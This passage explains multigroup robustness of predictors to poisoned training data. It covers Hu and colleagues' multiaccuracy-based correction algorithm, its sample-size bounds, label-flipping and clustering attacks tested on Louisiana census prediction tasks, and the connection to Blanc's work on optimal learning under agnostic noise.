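The first term is the change in how common positive members of C are, and the second is the change in how common each kind of member is. If C is the whole population, the second term is twice the total variation distance between the two input distributions. The failure probability δ now covers the draws of both samples for a fixed pair of distributions, whereas in the stronger version the guarantee must hold for every corrupted dataset at once, given one good draw of the clean inputs.

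The theory of domain adaptation, which studies models trained on one population and used on another, also separates these two kinds of shift. In a classical bound from *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a hypothesis's error on the new population is at most its error on the old one plus the distance between the input distributions and the distance between the labelling rules. Hu and colleagues apply the separation group by group and compare only the mean labels. Suppose D and D' have the same inputs but their labels differ on 20% of the population, with half of the changes in each direction. A bound that adds up the disagreements includes a term of 0.2, while Hu and colleagues' corresponding term for the whole population is zero because the changes cancel in the mean.

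The bound can be loose when a group becomes more common but is otherwise unchanged. Suppose the north branch grows from 20% of the data to 25%, every kind of applicant in the branch becomes more common in the same proportion, and 30% still repay. The first term is 0.015 and the second is 0.05, so the bound per member is 0.325 + 5ε. A learner that predicts the branch's repayment rate would not change its prediction. The bound in the stronger version is loose in the same way if someone adds 50 accurate records to the branch.

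### What the guarantee leaves out

A learner that always predicts 0.5 satisfies the definition with ε = 0, just as a constant learner can certify all its predictions. Hu and colleagues therefore look for learners that also predict at least about as well as the best predictor in a benchmark class.

Individual predictions may change while the mean stays the same. Suppose half of the north-branch applicants repaid and half did not, and the adversary swaps the two halves' labels. The distance for the branch is zero, but a learner that satisfies the definition for the branch may reverse its prediction for every applicant in it. A certificate for a single prediction would rule this out. Adding each input to 𝒞 as its own group would not help much, because a single input is usually such a small share of the population that the tolerance ε covers any change in its prediction.

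The definition also does not cover decisions that depend on a threshold. Suppose the lender approves everyone whose predicted probability of repayment is at least 50%, and the clean model gives every north-branch applicant 45%. With 20 false labels, the definition allows a rise of 10 points, which could take all of them to 55% and turn 200 rejections into approvals. Even if the south branch's data is untouched, its mean may move by 1.25 points when ε = 0.005, enough to take every applicant there from 50.5% to 49.5% and so reject them all.

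Hu and colleagues acknowledge this gap for predictors whose outputs other people use to choose actions, and leave open whether those actions would be robust. If a lender approved each applicant at random, with the predicted probability, a group's expected approval rate would equal its mean prediction. This would keep the guarantee, but few applicants would accept a lottery.

The bounds are weak for small groups because ε does not shrink with group size. With ε = 0.005, the mean prediction for an untouched group can move by up to 2.5 percentage points if the group makes up 20% of the population, by up to 25 points if it makes up 2%, and by any amount if it makes up 0.5% or less. In the Louisiana census data that Hu and colleagues use, people recorded as Asian make up about 2% of the records in each task. Hu and colleagues leave this group out of their main comparisons because an error measured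 as a share of the whole test set stays small for such a group, however bad the model's predictions are for its members.

Okoroafor's guarantee about accuracy on clean data also weights groups by their probability. Okoroafor calculates that correcting for this, so that every group with at least a share γ of the population gets the same accuracy per member, multiplies the sample size by 1/γ². For groups of 1%, the factor is 10,000. It falls to 1/γ, or 100, if each input belongs to a limited number of groups and the learner can list them.

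Finally, the guarantee directly covers only groups named in advance. Some other groups inherit a bound. For example, the union of two disjoint groups in 𝒞 has a bound equal to the sum of theirs. Intersections do not inherit one. Suppose a population has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and 𝒞 contains only the two races and the two sexes. Corruption could lower the mean prediction by 20 points for Black women and white men, and raise it by 20 points for Black men and white women, without changing the mean for any group in 𝒞.

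Naming a group also requires data on who belongs to it. The definition treats a group as a set of inputs, so the features must determine membership. But lenders and hospitals often lack reliable records of race or other sensitive attributes. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) states that a closely related property, multiaccuracy, cannot be guaranteed by any method without the true group attributes.

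## Multiaccuracy as the route to multigroup robustness

If a predictor has to match the mean label of each group in its training data, corruption in one group can't do much harm to another. Hu and colleagues prove that a learner is multigroup robust if it matches every group's mean label in whatever data it receives and the set of predictors it can return is not too rich. They also give an algorithm that corrects an existing learner to meet both conditions.

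### Matching the mean in every group

A predictor p is multiaccurate on a distribution D, with tolerance ε, if every group C in 𝒞 satisfies

|E[(y − p(x)) · 1[x ∈ C]]| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the gap between the group's mean label and its mean prediction, multiplied by the group's share of the population. In the lender's records, 200 of the 1,000 applicants come from the north branch. Suppose 120 of them repaid. With ε = 0.005, the mean prediction for the branch must be between 57.5% and 62.5%.

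A predictor can pass this test by predicting 60% for every north-branch applicant, even if repayment depends strongly on income. Multicalibration is stricter because it applies the test separately at each predicted value within a group. Among north-branch applicants with a prediction of 80%, for example, it requires that about 80% repay. Hu and colleagues take both ideas from a 2018 fairness paper by Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues.

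Corrupted data need not be a fair sample of any distribution, so the learner can aim for multiaccuracy only on its own dataset, not on the population. This means replacing the expectation with an average over the training examples.

### Why matching the mean is enough

Let p be the predictor from the clean dataset S and p' the one from the corrupted dataset S', each multiaccurate on its own dataset with tolerance ε. For a group C, let P be the sum of p(x) over its members in S, Q the sum of p'(x) over the same members, and Q' the sum of p'(x) over its members in S'. As before, Y_C and Y'_C are the numbers of members with label 1. Four inequalities lead from P to Q:

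1. |P − Y_C| ≤ εn, because p is multiaccurate on S.
2. |Y_C − Y'_C| is the change in the number of positive labels.
3. |Y'_C − Q'| ≤ εm, because p' is multiaccurate on S'.
4. |Q' − Q| ≤ Σ_{x ∈ C} |μ(x) − μ'(x)|, because both sums use p', and each inserted or deleted member changes the sum by at most 1.

Adding these and dividing by n gives

|P − Q|/n ≤ dist_C(S, S') + (1 + m/n)ε.

The bribed employee in the earlier example changed 20 north-branch labels from "not repaid" to "repaid". With ε = 0.005, the clean model's predictions for the branch's 200 applicants add up to between 115 and 125, and the corrupted model's add up to between 135 and 145. The sum can therefore rise by at most 30, which is 0.03 of the dataset. The south branch's records are the same in both datasets, so both models' sums for that branch lie within 5 of the same number of repaid loans and differ by at most 10.

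The proof doesn't depend on how the learner found its predictors. It depends on what happened in other groups only through the factor m/n in the tolerance, so an adversary can weaken the guarantee for every group by inserting a great many examples anywhere. If the dataset grows tenfold, (1 + m/n)ε rises from 2ε to 11ε.

### From the training data to new inputs

This bound covers only the inputs in S, so a learner can satisfy it without being multigroup robust, which concerns fresh inputs from the population. For example, suppose the training inputs are all different and the learner repeats their recorded labels. For any new input, it predicts 1 if the dataset contains an odd number of labels equal to 1, and 0 otherwise. This learner matches every group's mean label exactly on any such dataset, but flipping one label in group A reverses its prediction for every new member of group B.

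If a predictor is fixed before a random sample of n points is drawn, the sample reliably estimates a group's average weighted by the group's share. The probability that this weighted average differs between the sample and the population by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, the bound is about 0.07%.

But p' depends on the sample, because the adversary sees the sample before choosing S' and can steer the learner towards whichever predictor behaves most differently on the sample than on the population. The sample averages must therefore be accurate simultaneously for every group and every predictor that the learner could return on any dataset, a property called uniform convergence. Learning theorists normally apply it to learners trained on clean data, but Hu and colleagues point out that they need it for a learner whose data an unrestricted adversary has corrupted.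 It still holds because the averages are over the clean inputs in S, and because the adversary can only choose among the learner's possible outputs.

If the learner is multiaccurate on its own data with tolerance ε₁, and uniform convergence holds with tolerance ε₂, the learner is multigroup robust with tolerance

(1 + m/n)ε₁ + 2ε₂.

The last term allows for one error of ε₂ in the mean of p and another in the mean of p'.

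The weaker adversary changes the distribution but not the individual records. The corrupted data are therefore a fair sample of the new distribution, and a standard multiaccurate learner works unchanged. If the learner is multiaccurate with tolerance ε, it is multigroup robust to distribution shift with tolerance 2ε.

### An algorithm that corrects a predictor

Hu and colleagues' algorithm starts with the predictor that some existing learner returns:

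1. Look for a group in 𝒞 whose mean prediction and mean label in the training data differ by more than ε, after weighting by the group's share. If there is none, stop.
2. If the predictions are too high, lower the prediction for every member of the group by ε. If they are too low, raise it by ε.
3. Set any prediction below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, then return to step 1.

Suppose a lender has 100 records, the groups are applicants at the north branch and applicants under 30, and ε = 0.1. The original predictor predicts 0.5 for everyone.

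| | Records | Repaid | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, north and under 30 | 20 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Prediction, north and older | 40 | 37 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Prediction, elsewhere and under 30 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Prediction, elsewhere and older | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean error, north branch | 60 | 43 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
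| Mean error, under 30 | 40 | 11 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Squared loss | 100 | 58 | 0.250 | 0.230 | 0.212 |

The initial predictions for the north branch add up to 30, but 43 of its applicants repaid. The mean error is −13/100, so the algorithm raises every prediction in the branch to 0.6. That includes the branch's younger applicants, so the error for the under-30s rises from 0.09 to 0.11. The second round corrects the under-30s, and the algorithm stops because both errors are now within the tolerance. The result is crude, since 37 of the 40 older north-branch applicants repaid but their prediction is only 0.6.

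Correcting one group can undo part of an earlier correction, so it is not obvious that the algorithm ever stops. The proof uses the squared loss, which is the average of (y − p(x))² over the training data. Let G be the size of the group's weighted mean error and r the group's share of the data. Before clipping, one round lowers the squared loss by exactly

2εG − rε².

Since G is above ε and r is at most 1, the loss falls by more than ε². Clipping can only lower the loss further, because the labels are 0 or 1. In the example, the first round has G = 0.13 and r = 0.6, so the loss falls by 0.026 − 0.006 = 0.020, as in the table.

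The squared loss starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² rounds. If the initial predictor gives everyone 0.5, the squared loss starts at 0.25, which lowers the limit to 1/(4ε²), or 25 rounds in the example.

Earlier multiaccuracy algorithms draw fresh examples for each correction. Hu and colleagues instead check the entire training set in every round, because their proof requires the final predictor to match the means in that dataset. If the original training data are no longer available, one can run the correction on a second dataset, but the guarantee against the stronger adversary then applies only to the data used for the correction.

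On clean data, with a large enough sample, the correction raises the predictor's squared loss on the population by at most 2ε. This guarantee is loose unless ε is very small. At ε = 0.05 it allows a rise of 0.1, while always predicting 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25.

### How much data the proof requires

Each round changes one of |𝒞| groups in one of two directions, so it has at most 2|𝒞| possible outcomes. If the original learner can return K different predictors, the corrected learner can return at most about K(2|𝒞|)^(1/ε²). Applying the bound for a single predictor to all of these, Hu and colleagues show that uniform convergence holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

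n ≥ ln(K(2|𝒞|)^(1/ε² + 1)/δ) / (2ε²).

Using the same ε for both conditions, the final tolerance is (3 + m/n)ε, or 4ε if the dataset keeps its size.

Take eight groups, such as white people, Black people, men, women and the four combinations of these. If the algorithm starts from a constant prediction, then K = 1, and the required sample is roughly as follows, leaving out δ, which adds less than 2% when it is 1%:

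| ε | Records needed | Final tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14,000 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 222,000 | 0.2 |
| 0.0025 | 35 billion | 0.01 |

The amount of data required grows with 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε requires about 16 times as much. Starting from a trained model requires more data. For example, a logistic regression with 47 features has 48 parameters. With 32 bits per parameter, there are 2^1536 possible predictors, which adds about 213,000 records to the requirement at ε = 0.05.

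The income dataset in Hu and colleagues' experiments has 20,667 records, which is enough for ε = 0.1 with a constant start. But the resulting tolerance of 0.4 is too loose to limit the change in any group defined by race and sex. A group's weighted shift can't exceed its share of the population, and the largest of these groups, white men, makes up about 36% of the records if race and sex are roughly independent.

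Counting predictors gives a very pessimistic bound when there are few groups. Suppose the algorithm starts from a constant and sorts people by sex and three race categories (white, Black and other). It gives the same prediction to everyone in each of the six combinations, so sampling error in a group's mean comes only from the sizes of those combinations. With 20,667 training records, a standard bound puts that error below 0.015 for all such predictors at once, with probability above 99%. Running the algorithm with ε = 0.005 would give a tolerance of 2 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.015 = 0.04, or about 11 percentage points for white men.

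This shortcut does not apply to a corrected logistic regression or neural network, because their predictions vary within each combination. For those models, the experiments test whether the correction works against particular attacks, at sample sizes where the published bound gives no useful guarantee.

### Why multiaccuracy is necessary

A learner that always predicts 0.5 is multigroup robust but not multiaccurate. Getting the overall mean label right on clean data is a very weak test of accuracy, but Hu and colleagues prove that any multigroup robust learner that passes it must also be multiaccurate, provided uniform convergence holds.

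The proof compares the clean dataset S with two relabelled copies. In S₀, every label is 0, and in S₁, every label is 1. In the lender's data, where 120 of the 200 north-branch applicants repaid, the argument runs as follows, ignoring the small tolerances:

- A learner that gets the overall mean right must predict about 0 for everyone when it trains on S₀. No prediction is negative, so the mean for the north branch is also about 0.
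- Getting from S₀ to S requires changing 120 north-branch labels, a distance of 0.12. Multigroup robustness therefore limits the branch's weighted mean prediction on S to 0.12.
- On S₁, the learner must predict about 1 for everyone, which gives the branch a weighted mean of 0.20.
- Getting from S₁ to S requires changing the other 80 labels, a distance of 0.08. The weighted mean on S is therefore at least 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12.

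The two limits meet at the branch's actual repayment rate. The same argument applies to every group in 𝒞. If the learner is multigroup robust with tolerance ε₁, gets the overall mean right to within ε₂, and has uniform convergence with tolerance ε₃, then it is multiaccurate with tolerance ε₁ + ε₂ + 2ε₃.

This extends a limit from *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, which shows that a learner can't guarantee multiaccuracy without the true group attributes. A learner that gets the overall mean right can't guarantee multigroup robustness without them either.

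### Tests on census data

Hu and colleagues tested the correction on three prediction tasks from 2018 census survey data for Louisiana:

| Task | Records | Share with label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 20,667 | 33% |
| In employment | 43,589 | 41% |
| Covered by public health insurance | 16,879 | 41% |

They also used bank-marketing and law-school datasets. They trained five types of model: logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, a two-layer neural network, and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They then corrected each model using the same corrupted data, so the method needed no trusted records.

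The main experiment changes white men's labels from 0 to 1 at random and measures the effect on other groups in the test data. The table gives the weighted mean error for white women on the income task, in hundredths. Besides the correction, it includes results for label sanitisation, which repairs labels using neighbouring records, and for a robust logistic regression designed to limit the influence of outliers.

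| White men's 0s changed to 1 | Logistic regression | With sanitisation | Robust version | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15 | −0.17 | 8.06 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 7.94 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.29 | 7.93 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 7.91 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 1.62 | 7.89 | 0.28 |

The test labels stay the same throughout, so the change down each column is the shift in white women's mean prediction, weighted by their share of the records. Multigroup robustness limits this weighted shift to ε here, because no white woman's record has changed. Dividing by white women's share, roughly 35%, shows that the ordinary model's mean prediction for white women rises by about 2.8 percentage points when 70% of white men's 0s become 1s. With the correction, it rises by less than 0.2 points. The harm to white women is modest, given how heavily the attack corrupts the white men's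 labels.

The robust logistic regression barely changes, so it comes close to satisfying the definition under this attack. But its mean prediction for white women is about 23 points too high even on clean data. The converse rules out this combination of robustness and group-level error only for learners that get the overall mean right.

The problem would not have shown up in accuracy. The ordinary model classified 73% of white women correctly when trained on clean data and 77% at the highest noise rate, compared with 73% and 76% for the corrected model. The researchers chose the cut-off between the two labels on separate validation data, which can offset a general rise in the predicted probabilities.

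The form of logistic regression may explain why the error appears in this group. Without regularisation, a logistic regression with a yes-or-no feature for sex has a mean prediction for women equal to their mean label in the training data, and a feature for race does the same for white people. But a model with only these two features has no separate term for white women, so it can match both means while its predictions are too high for white women and too low for white men, whose labels the attack has raised.

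Changing white men's labels from 1 to 0 lowered the predictions for other groups instead of raising them. Corrupting the labels of Black men, a smaller group, had much less effect on the predictions for other groups.

Another attack adds records and leaves the existing ones alone. It adapts Jagielski and colleagues' clustering attack, but it can't use any member of the target group:

1. Cluster a separate set of records.
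2. Find the clusters that contain enough white women, the target group.
3. Take the white men in those clusters with label 0 and change their labels to 1.
4. Add one or more copies of these white men to the training data.

The added men resemble the women under attack, so a model that generalises from the men to the women will make mistakes on the women. On the income task, one or two copies were enough to worsen the errors of logistic regression, nearest neighbours and the neural network. The attack also affected Black men and women, whom it did not target. After the correction, the mean errors stayed close to zero no matter how many copies the attack added, and accuracy did not fall.

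On the health-insurance task, the label changes significantly affected other groups only for logistic regression. Decision trees and XGBoost were already robust without correction in all three census tasks, and correcting the decision trees changed nothing. Hu and colleagues explain that the features include race and sex and that the trees had no depth limit, so a tree can split on group membership and then learn each group separately. This resembles training one model for each group, and it should work less well if the lender removes race and sex from the data.

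The label-flipping experiments in *Fragile Giants* showed that the same flexibility harms the corrupted group. A model that isolates groups protects each group from corruption in other groups' data, but not from corruption in its own.

The attacks in these experiments are weaker than the adversary in the theorem. The label changes are random, and the added points come from a simple method that does not account for the correction. The groups, defined by race and sex, are also few and disjoint, so training a separate model for each group would have been a practical alternative. The algorithm's main advantage over separate models is with large collections of overlapping groups, which these experiments do not test.

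### Multiaccuracy and optimal learning from noisy labels

Blanc (2026) arrives at multiaccuracy from a different problem, that of reaching the optimal error η under agnostic noise with a randomised hypothesis.

Blanc uses the labels 1 and −1. Let h be a randomised hypothesis and h̄(x) its average answer on input x, so that h̄(x) = 0 means a fair coin toss. For any hypothesis c in H, the probability that h disagrees with c is (1 − E[c(x)h̄(x)])/2, and the probability that the recorded label does is (1 − E[c(x)y])/2. Subtracting one from the other gives

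Pr[h(x) ≠ c(x)] − Pr[y ≠ c(x)] = ½ · E[c(x)(y − h̄(x))].

The first probability is the error of h if c is the target. The second is the share of labels that the adversary must have corrupted if c is the target. An optimal learner keeps the difference below ε for every c in H, because it doesn't know which one is the target. By the equation, this is the same as requiring

E[c(x)(y − h̄(x))] ≤ 2ε for every c in H,

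which is Blanc's definition of multiaccuracy with tolerance 2ε. The two properties are therefore equivalent.

In the earlier attack with two targets that differ only on x\*, this condition forces the optimal answer. If h is correct everywhere else, the condition requires h̄(x\*) ≥ 0 for one target and h̄(x\*) ≤ 0 for the other, up to the tolerance, so the learner must toss a coin on x\*.

The "groups" in this equivalence are the hypotheses. A hypothesis c divides the inputs into those it labels 1 and those it labels −1, and the condition compares the mean errors on the two sides. This is weaker than requiring each side's error to be small. For example, if the predictions are 0.1 too low for everyone and c divides the population in half, the errors cancel and the condition holds for c, even though each half has a weighted error of 0.05 under Hu and colleagues' definition.

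The gap closes if H also contains the two constant hypotheses and the opposite of every hypothesis. The constants bound the overall mean error, and adding this bound to the condition for c leaves only the errors on the points that c labels 1. An optimal agnostic learner for such a class is then multiaccurate, in Hu and colleagues' sense, on every group that a hypothesis in H picks out. By their result for the weaker adversary, it is also multigroup robust to distribution shift on those groups.

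The connection extends to malicious and nasty noise if the predictor is also calibrated over the whole population, rather than within each group. Blanc shows that a fixed adjustment to a calibrated, multiaccurate predictor achieves the optimal error under malicious noise, and the optimal 3η/2 under nasty noise when D is unknown. The adjustment moves each predicted probability away from one half, within the same limits as in his learner for malicious noise. Blanc calls this approach "overkill" because his own learner reaches the same error with fewer examples and fewer runs of ERM.
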